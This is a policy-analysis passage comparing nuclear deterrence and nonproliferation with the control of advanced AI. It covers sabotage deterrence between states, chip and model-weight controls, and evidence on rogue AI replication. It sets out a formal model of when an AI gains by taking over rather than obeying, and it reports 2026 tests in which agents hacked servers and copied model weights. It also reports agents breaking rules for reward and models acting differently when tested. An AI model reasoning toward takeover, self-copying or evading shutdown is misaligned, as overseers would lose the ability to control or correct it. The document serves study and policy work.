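Hendrycks and his co-authors want inspections to solve the problem, and expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because states need inspections to see whether anyone has crossed the line, but their leverage to demand inspections comes from threatening whoever crosses it. They could threaten something else instead, such as industries unrelated to AI, but this would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail.

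Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. If other communication fails, a state would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

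The power grid example is of limited help because everyone already agrees that blacking out a country is an attack, and only the amount of damage that would trigger retaliation is vague. Companies, by contrast, train large models openly all the time. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, by today's norms, firing missiles at the data centre would be the outrage. Norms can change, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, but both governments would have to change theirs before a crisis.

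Hendrycks and Khoja have a better answer to the objection that nobody might know who carried out an attack. Punishment requires knowing who the culprit is, but a sabotaged training run fails whether or not its owner finds out who did it. MAIM can therefore do without the first condition on the list. However, untraceable sabotage is a poor way to communicate, because the owner of a project that fails without explanation does not learn who objects to it or what would satisfy them.

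### How much sabotage could achieve

Even a state that saw the line clearly would have to be able to stop the project. MIRI doubts that it could, because developers can return to a version of the model from before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. *Refining MAIM* describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but never stopped them. The paper concedes that a handful of games is thin evidence. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Rehman and Karl Mueller, similarly argue that neither country can hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

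Slowing a project down may not be enough to deter a state from pursuing it. Racing is still worthwhile if the project's chance of success after sabotage, multiplied by the value the state places on success, exceeds the project's cost. By this calculation, a government that values dominance at a hundred times the cost of the project will go on unless sabotage pushes its chance of success below 1 percent. The RAND critics add that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Leaders are often more cautious than this calculation suggests, and some might not risk an enormous investment on a project that would probably fail, but fear of what a rival might do could push them to go ahead.

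Saboteurs who want a stronger threat have to escalate towards punishment, and the two countries leading in AI both have nuclear weapons. In 2018 the American government declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China would have to consider this before sabotaging an American project, so the sabotage can itself be deterred. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's seemingly harmless activity. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a state might do so again if it could see a recursion under way.

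Much depends on how large *G* is. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. If those forces could still retaliate after a first strike, coming first in AI is worth much less, and so is stopping whoever is ahead. Wildeford and Delaney similarly argue that a country that can steal the leader's model weights may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage.

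Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might race anyway. They think the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down and show everyone what it intended. They also argue that most of the dangers the critics describe come from the race itself, since frightened states will try to sabotage each other with or without MAIM, and more recklessly if they have never discussed red lines. This is probably their best argument, but it supports talks and inspections more than it supports the threats.

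Mazarr would keep the talks but replace the threats with a promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries would also watch each other closely, try to stay level in AI, and make their societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience. Mazarr expects AI to advance gradually and unevenly, so that no single step gives one side absolute power. If one side did suddenly pull far ahead, the promise not to attack would be most needed and hardest to keep.

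Delaney has estimated the probability that the whole argument holds, taking the United States as the leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will sabotage American projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 percent. Lowering or raising all three estimates by ten percentage points changes the result to 15 or 39 percent, so it is only a rough guide. It is a fairly generous estimate from a co-author of one of the main critiques, but it is still well short of what anyone would want from a system meant to prevent disaster.

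### Whether a shared danger restrains the racers

An AI out of control would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that this threat alone would not restrain countries once a race has begun.

A simplified version of his model shows why. Let *q* be the chance that the first country to deploy a very advanced AI causes a catastrophe, in which every country loses *D*. If there is no catastrophe, the first country gains *V* and the others gain nothing. A country that goes first can expect (1 − *q*)*V* − *qD*, while one that lets its rival go first can expect −*qD*. The difference is (1 − *q*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*, the size of the catastrophe.

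With *V* at 100, *q* at 10 percent and *D* at 2,000, the first country to deploy can expect to lose 110 and the second 200. If neither deployed, both would lose nothing. But a country that is sure its rival will deploy would do better to deploy first, even if the catastrophe were ten times worse. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, can avoid retaliation by not attacking.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the rival will go ahead whatever happens and that the danger is the same whoever wins. Tan compares the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts. In that model, both can hold back if the harm from losing control outweighs the advantage of coming first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites the similar view that the race is a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is the only sound course for rational states.

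A penalty that falls only on the country that deploys would not cancel out in this way. Tan recommends legal liability for unsafe deployment, along with sharing the winner's prize. Sabotage would also penalize mainly the racer, so supporters of MAIM could use Tan's argument, as long as the sabotage worked.

### Threatening an AI

Deterrence theory describes actors such as governments, but an AI may not be that kind of actor. If a developer warned its systems that any attempt to escape control would end in permanent shutdown, the same five conditions would have to hold for the warning to deter them.

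Identifying the attacker could be difficult, because a rogue AI might run as thousands of copies. An operator who catches one copy breaking into a computer still doesn't know which others would do the same, and many may be doing ordinary work for customers. Wildeford and Delaney ask who there would be to punish if a swarm with no clear operator attacked.

It is also unclear what an AI would fear losing, since it has no cities or population. Deleting one copy may hardly matter if others go on pursuing the same goal. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a blog post marking a year since the book of that name, describes OpenAI's agents taking "self-sacrificial action" during the summer of 2026. The three writers campaign against building superintelligence and were summarising other people's accounts. If they are right, threatening to end a single agent's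 run would have had little effect.

Nobody knows what goals an advanced AI would have. Training rewards a system for what it does, and Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. People could therefore threaten something the AI does not value. But an AI needs to keep running to achieve almost any goal, and mathematical work on idealised agents suggests that most goals give them a reason to avoid shutdown. If people could carry out a threat to shut down every copy, that threat might therefore work even on an AI whose goals nobody understood.

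People who threaten to shut down an AI would have to be able to do so after it had made its first move. This is the equivalent of a second-strike capability. It is plausible if the AI runs on one known site and cannot interfere with the power supply or the people who control it. But if the AI copies itself elsewhere, which the threat was meant to prevent, it also escapes the punishment. Rendall and colleagues think a superintelligence could easily spread in this way, or persuade people to leave it running.

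Developers can provide a visible line by writing rules that a model can read, but it is harder to know whether a threat attached to those rules has any effect. Rendall and colleagues report that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently. This is some evidence that observation affects their behaviour, which deterrence requires. It also means that a system that behaves well in tests may not behave well when it has no reason to expect to be caught.

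### What an AI would have to gain from a takeover

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when a purely calculating AI would do better to seize control than to obey. In this model the AI earns a reward *r* at every step for as long as it runs. It values a reward one step later at γ times as much, so a γ close to 1 means that it cares about the distant future. While it obeys, people shut it down with probability *p* at each step. It can also take over, which costs it *C* once and ends the risk of shutdown for good. The two choices are worth:

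- Obeying: *r* / (1 − γ(1 − *p*))
- Taking over: γ*r* / (1 − γ) − *C*

If γ is 0.99 and *p* is 1 percent, obeying is worth about 50*r* and taking over is worth 99*r* − *C*. The AI therefore gains by taking over unless *C* is more than about 49*r*. A short-sighted AI with a γ of 0.9 would obey even if *C* were zero, because taking over means losing the first step's reward, and the AI values later rewards too little to make up for that loss.

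Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, so the AI never risks punishment. Suppose instead that a takeover succeeds with probability *s*, and that the only penalty for trying is permanent shutdown if it fails. An attempt is then worth *s* × 99*r*. The table shows how high *s* would have to be for the AI to try, with γ still at 0.99.

| Chance per step that people shut down an obedient AI | Value of obeying | Takeover pays if its chance of success is above |
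|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2*r* | 9% |
| 1% | 50.3*r* | 51% |
| 0.1% | 91.0*r* | 92% |
| 0 | 100*r* | never |

An AI that expects people to shut it down soon anyway has little to lose by rebelling, so threatening to shut it down will hardly deter it. The threat works much better if the AI expects to keep running as long as it obeys.

These numbers describe an imaginary agent. Nobody has shown that today's models, or future ones, add up discounted rewards in this way. But even without the formula, a threat is more effective when it comes with an assurance that the other side will be left alone if it complies, as is familiar from dealings between states.

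### Promises instead of threats

The assurance could be part of a bargain in which a developer promises to keep the weights of models it retires, or to set aside some compute for an AI to use as it likes, if the AI reports its unwanted goals instead of hiding them. This could be worthwhile even with a badly misaligned AI, as long as people could partly satisfy its goals without giving up much.

The table overstates how well such a promise would deter a takeover, because it assumes that the AI earns the same reward afterward as before. An AI with goals of its own might achieve far more once nobody could interfere. If it earned ten times as much at each step, then even with a promise never to shut it down, a takeover with a 10 percent chance of success would be slightly worse than obeying, and one with an 11 percent chance would be better. Developers would have to offer much more than survival,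 and they do not know what the AI wants.

The AI would also have to believe the developer's promises. It cannot sue a developer that breaks its word, and new managers or a new government might not feel bound by an old promise. It also has trouble checking whether an offer is real, because the developer controls most of what it sees and may be testing it with an invented situation.

People would have as much reason to distrust the AI. Delaney raises the same problem about the United States and China. The United States cannot easily make a credible promise now to respect China's sovereignty after gaining a decisive advantage, because nobody could then hold it to the promise. People also could not hold an AI to a bargain if it became much more powerful than they were. If the AI had many copies, it is also unclear whether an agreement with one would bind the rest.

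If people and an AI don't trust each other, both may want to strike first, even though both would prefer to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues call this a security dilemma, in which people fear that the AI will gain the upper hand and the AI expects them to shut it down. Saklakov reaches a similar conclusion for the case in which each side knows the other's incentives, finding that peace is stable only if the AI expects to lose by fighting. Verifying this for a real system could be extremely hard. A bargain therefore has the best chance of working while people can still enforce it, although they also need it least then.

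### Accidents that nobody chose

Threats and bargains both work by changing a decision. A loss of control may happen without anyone having decided on it.

No developer sets out to lose control of its own system. A developer could lose control during a project that every rival considered acceptable, without having crossed a line or received a warning. Threats can make developers more careful in advance, as liability does in other industries, and this could make an accident less likely, but threats are no use once an accident has begun. Under MAIM, a rival could try to disable a reckless project, but this would work only while the AI was still running in data centres the rival could reach.

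A state that tried to cripple a rival's AI through sabotage might instead cause the AI to escape control. In his essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman warns that feeding false data to a superintelligent AI, or tampering with its signals, might damage the features that keep it under control.

An AI could also do great harm without choosing a confrontation, as a by-product of pursuing a badly specified objective. Rendall and colleagues compare the problem to the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps carrying water after the house has flooded. A threat would affect the AI's behaviour only if the AI recognised that its actions would trigger the punishment.

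The incidents of 2026 fall somewhere between a developer's deliberate act and a mechanical failure. Rendall and colleagues cite the breach of Hugging Face as an example of AI systems knowingly breaking rules to obtain a reward. OpenAI had not chosen that breach, but the agents were pursuing a goal and might have responded to different incentives. To deter them, however, someone would have had to foresee what they might do and convince them in advance that they would not gain from it.

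Nuclear deterrence has the same gap. Threatening Moscow does not prevent a false alarm in Washington or an unauthorised launch by an officer, so governments rely on chains of command and physical locks to guard against these. Rehman notes that these safeguards are ways of controlling people. With AI, developers also have to control the system itself, which may be able to outwit them.

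## Controlling the material: uranium, chips and model weights

Deterrence is meant to influence someone who could already do the damage. Nuclear control also works earlier, by keeping most people from ever getting a weapon. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium in a form that doesn't occur in nature, and producing that material takes industrial plants that are hard to hide. People who want to control AI in the same way need an ingredient that is just as scarce, and most of them have settled on chips.

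### How inspectors keep track of uranium

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which can't. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235. The two kinds are so alike chemically and physically that separating them is difficult and expensive, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls this step the main barrier to making uranium for weapons. A typical power reactor runs on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is usually enriched to 90 percent or more, but anything from 20 percent up counts as highly enriched and could in principle be used in a bomb.

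Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To reach 5 percent, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. To reach 90 percent, it has to remove only about 130 more. By the standard measure of enrichment effort, producing reactor fuel at 5 percent takes about two-thirds of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, so inspectors have to watch civilian fuel as well.

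The other route is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. A country has to reprocess the spent fuel in another specialised plant to extract the plutonium.

Governments declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the declarations against their own measurements. To judge whether a discrepancy is large enough to matter, they use a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

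Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says these figures allow for losses in manufacturing and serve mainly to plan inspections, so they are not the least that a bomb needs, as people often assume. Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity between visits. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is chronically short of money. The threshold therefore reflects budgets and politics as well as physics.

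IAEA safeguards are still a large operation. In 2024 the agency applied them in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

The system fails when a government shuts the inspectors out. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. That uranium contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of even one significant quantity within a month, and by the end of July 2025 it was telling Iran that a check was overdue, according to a 2026 IAEA report. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency still could not establish the stockpile's size, composition or location.

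Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). As of 19 November 2026, Iran had not let the IAEA back into any of the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The inspectors do at least know what material they are looking for and roughly how much there was.

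Scarce material is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* argues that a determined country would manage to build one with time and luck, and that only nine countries have one because nearly all the others weighed the benefits and drawbacks and decided against it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promised not to build nuclear weapons, also needed the superpowers' support. One of the works that Hatz reviewed argues that they gave it only once each was vulnerable to the other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading.

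That agreement is under strain. Williams (2026) notes in *Disarmament by Replacement* that the treaty's spring 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Williams adds that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. This is discouraging for efforts to control AI, because nearly every government and large company wants more of it. Controls on its ingredients would face much stronger demand than controls on uranium ever did.

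### Chips as the scarce ingredient

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that computing power is easier to govern than the data or algorithms that also go into an AI model. Large amounts of it are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell it, regulators can count it, and a handful of companies make nearly all the advanced chips that provide it. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Uranium, by comparison, comes from mines in more than a dozen countries.

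A rough calculation shows how many chips a large project needs. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (each number in the weights) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using every parameter for every token, would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A good AI chip might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so the job would occupy about 38,000 chips for three months. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 50 megawatts, roughly what 40,000 American homes use. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, although it looks much like other data centres.

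Inspectors of nuclear weapons have an advantage because nuclear material emits radiation they can detect. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads. A chip emits nothing that an inspector could use to determine whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

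Chips also have an enormous legitimate market. Jensen Huang has complained that a billion people own Nvidia's graphics chips, which is a fair objection to treating every chip like uranium. Regulators would have to concentrate on the specialised chips used in data centres, and even those are used mostly for ordinary business. Regulators do have one advantage with chips, which become outdated within several years, whereas weapons uranium lasts as long as anyone is likely to want it. A country cut off from new chips would gradually fall behind even if it kept all its old ones.

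AI's closest equivalent to a significant quantity is a threshold of training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, about a twelfth of the example above. Such a threshold is hard to keep up to date because algorithms improve. The IAEA still uses the 25 kilograms it had set by 1980, since the physics of a bomb doesn't change. But if better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given model every year, the run that takes 38,000 chips today would take fewer than 5,000 in three years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models with the same abilities, and each cut would bring more ordinary companies under inspection.

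### Export controls and smuggling

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the limits several times. AI Frontiers points to reports of large-scale smuggling as evidence that chips get past even tight controls. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

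For training, a leak of chips matters less than a leak of uranium. Someone who diverts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 may have enough for a bomb, while 25 smuggled chips are only about 1/1,500 of what the training run above would need. Smugglers would have to move tens of thousands of chips, then install them together and power them. This may be why the scale of the smuggling in those reports is more worrying than the smuggling itself.

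Renting has been an easier way round the controls, because a Chinese company could use Nvidia's chips in a data centre in another country without importing any. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). It is too early to know how well the rule works. According to unnamed sources in the Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad. If that is right, restricting access to chips slows a capable developer but does not stop it.

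An AI Frontiers article argues that export controls can only delay a country's access to chips. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and the article predicts that Chinese companies will eventually catch up. The value of the controls therefore depends on how the controlling country uses the delay. The same is partly true of uranium, since several countries built their own enrichment plants when nobody would sell them the material. But very few customers have a commercial reason to want weapons-grade uranium, while the market for better chips is worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

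### Checking an agreement about AI

Unlike export controls, a treaty would need China's consent, and each side would want proof that the other was complying. Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic about verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker concluded that, with preparation, governments could reduce the difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control had managed before. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system already in place that they could extend quickly once the political will existed.

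Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through what an agreement between the United States and China might look like. Each country would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that were hard to falsify, and a joint secretariat would compare these with inventories of chips and ask for access if something didn't add up. Chips might eventually produce cryptographic evidence of how their owners had used them, without disclosing the details of the training. (Chips that stop working without authorisation would go further still.)

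This would limit surprises without limiting AI itself, because either side could train whatever it liked as long as it disclosed it. Daley deliberately chose this modest version, but even it assumes that both countries would rather have warning of the other's work than keep their own secret. A country that expected a short lead to become permanent would have no reason to join.

Inspections that reassure one country can also show it where the other is vulnerable. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. The two countries never agreed, and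 the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley thinks the problem is worse with AI because solving one part of it can aggravate another. Inspectors with better analytical tools would catch more cheating, but they could also infer more about a laboratory's methods from the same records. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, another article from AI Frontiers, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of relying on futuristic technology. The auditors would probably detect more than any chip could, but they would also see most of what the companies want to keep secret, so the proposal depends on the political will that was missing in 1963.

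Records of compute would not show what a model can do, either. An inspector could confirm that a training run used the declared 10^26 operations without learning whether the resulting model was dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that any trained expert can check against an objective standard. Researchers are studying how AI models work internally, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept.

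Even the nuclear model is in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

### Why weights are different

Even if all of this worked, and governments knew where every large group of chips was and what it was training, they would still not control the finished models, because a model's weights are a file that can be copied.

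A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A link that carries 10 billion bits per second can transfer it in about 13 minutes.

| Speed of the connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

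The last row is the most useful to a defender. If a developer limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights, stealing them takes months instead of minutes, and the developer has far longer to notice. But the limit is harder to maintain when the same computers serve millions of customers, and it doesn't stop an employee with physical access to the drives from taking the weights.

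Copying also defeats the IAEA's basic method. Inspectors can detect that uranium has been diverted because it is missing from the store. Someone who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so a later audit would find nothing missing. The developer has to catch the copying while it happens or find traces of it in the logs afterwards.

Whoever has the copy needs much less hardware to run the model than the developer needed to train it. The trillion-parameter model uses about two operations per parameter for each token it produces, so the compute used in training would be enough to produce 60 trillion tokens, three times as many as the model was trained on. Memory is usually the tighter constraint, but a single server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, can hold the weights with room to spare. Training took 38,000 chips, nearly 5,000 times as many.

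A thief can't use a stolen kilogram of uranium to make more, whereas stolen model weights can be copied. Controls that would catch anyone trying to train such a model would miss nearly everyone who only wanted to run one, including people who had helped an AI to copy itself.

Often nobody has to steal a model's weights, because the developer publishes them. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, whose weights anyone can also download. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but it cost a tenth as much to run (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

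Even governments that want tighter controls seem to accept that nobody can recall published weights. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies but exempt anything developers have already made public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Gibbons quotes two experts who wrote in Foreign Affairs that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a capability that anyone can use and improve. Governments published a good deal about reactors, and the basic physics of the bomb has been public for decades, but a reader still needed uranium to build a bomb. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has the finished product and needs only a computer powerful enough to run it.

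### Whether nonproliferation is the wrong model

The AI Frontiers article argues that these differences are a reason to stop using nonproliferation as a guide to AI. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel whose members supply material for power stations to some countries and withhold it from those that want weapons. This works only because outsiders can't get the material any other way. According to the article, suppliers can't withhold anything in AI as effectively. Chips come closest, but their makers' dominance is temporary and better algorithms can partly replace them. If open models a little behind the best are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the most advanced hardware will not prevent most of the uses that matter.

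The article instead recommends relying on bodies that set standards for technologies everyone has, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, and on regulators like the US Food and Drug Administration. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) carried a similar recommendation, that policymakers concentrate on norms of responsible behaviour and learn from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, argue that governing AI domestically is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

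This argument is persuasive about AI in general. Nobody is going to stop a technology with so many ordinary uses from spreading, and an "IAEA for AI" that tried would fail. The argument is less persuasive about the few largest systems, where people who worry about a loss of control usually expect it to start. Aviation standards work because airlines and governments want planes to land safely, and because everyone can learn from a crash. Similar standards for AI would protect poorly against a developer in a hurry, or against an accident so severe that its lessons would come too late.

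Supporters of chip controls can also accept most of the criticism. They need chips to be scarce enough that a project with tens of thousands of them stands out, but not as scarce as plutonium. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", one of the proposals in Hatz's review, would have a group of countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together restrict chip supplies to countries that refused to join. The group would have the same problem as the nuclear club, because countries outside it would see rich states keeping the best technology for themselves. Sharing the benefits is meant to answer that complaint, but the members would have to be much more generous than the nuclear powers have been.

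Better algorithms will probably weaken the chip bottleneck over time, as AI Frontiers says. But they also help whoever has the most chips. If a new method lets a small company train last year's best model on 5,000 chips, a large company can use it to train a better one on 500,000. The largest systems may therefore still need hardware that regulators can find, even as models that were once the largest spread beyond regulators' control.

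The number of chips an escaped AI can use limits what it can do next. One copy of the trillion-parameter model needs eight chips. Ten thousand separate copies would need 80,000, twice as many as the training run used, and an AI that wanted to train a better successor would need a comparable number in one place. Tracking large groups of chips would make it much harder to do either unnoticed, but it would not help anyone find the single server holding the first copy.

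## How an AI could keep running outside its developer's control

Unlike a warhead, an AI can copy itself, so finding the server that a rogue AI is running on solves the problem only if it has not already copied itself to another. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described this danger in its 2024 "rogue replication" threat model (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes). *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) credits METR with defining agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct threat.

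Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, distinguish between whether an AI would try to copy itself and whether it would succeed if it tried. Most measurements so far concern the second question.

### What a rogue AI would need

An AI needs a copy of its weights to run independently of its developer. The weights of the leading closed models are on their developers' computers, so the AI would have to get them past the developer's security. An open-weight model doesn't have that problem. In some of Palisade's tests, the agent worked out that the model was public and downloaded the weights, although nobody had suggested it.

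An agent can also keep running without a copy of the weights if it keeps its access to a model that someone else runs. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends questions to an outside model. The text files are easy to copy, but the agent depends on the model's supplier, which can close the account if it notices the agent. According to the post, these agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence but will probably be about as hard to get rid of as computer viruses.

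Hardware is more of an obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the open-weight models Palisade tested, takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single A100, an older chip, at $1 to $2 an hour. Running a hundred copies of the smaller model would therefore cost $72,000 to $144,000 a month.

A rogue AI would have to earn or steal that money, and it would need an account with a cloud company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for renting cloud computers. It also found that agents lost track of long tasks too often to work alone for long periods. The second finding quickly became outdated, since agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

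Stolen hardware costs nothing and requires no identity check, but its owner may notice that the machine is unusually busy. Each copy of the AI therefore has to last long enough, on average, to produce at least one successor before somebody removes it. Copying took only 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, including setting up the new machine.

### Tests up to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) was the first large attempt to measure separately an AI's ability to obtain resources, get model weights out of a developer's systems, set up a copy on new hardware and persist there. RepliBench found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks.

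Allowing ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 52 percent of the time. RepliBench also scored each task separately and never required a model to complete them all in one run. If a model had a 50 percent chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time. The scores are therefore better evidence of which obstacles remained than of how close a model was to escaping.

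The institute later reported that the success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. It had seen no model spontaneously try to replicate.

Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI agent could make a complete copy of itself. An agent running an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70 percent of the time, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine, so it didn't have to break in.

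Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed these two studies and found that they pointed in opposite directions. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", a rating of the evidence's quality, not the event's probability. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025. They also point out that fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get responsibly. This applies to every later test too, because it would be irresponsible to release a self-copying AI onto the internet to see how far it spreads.

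### The results of 2026

In May 2026 Palisade tested breaking in and copying together. An agent had to find a weakness in a website, use it to take over the site's server, and install a working model there along with the software that turned the model into an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions.

| Model directing the attempt | Weights it copied | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
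|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

The improvement within a year is striking, even with so few runs. Claude Opus 4.6 got the best score by installing somebody else's open-weight model, whereas the Qwen models copied themselves. Installing another model is a good test of skill, but it would not amount to an escape by Claude.

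Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. After a single prompt and no further human help, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to servers in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This was one demonstration, and chains failed far more often than they succeeded. In the more controlled version with the larger Qwen model, among runs without a refusal, the second step worked in 9 percent and the third in 6 percent.

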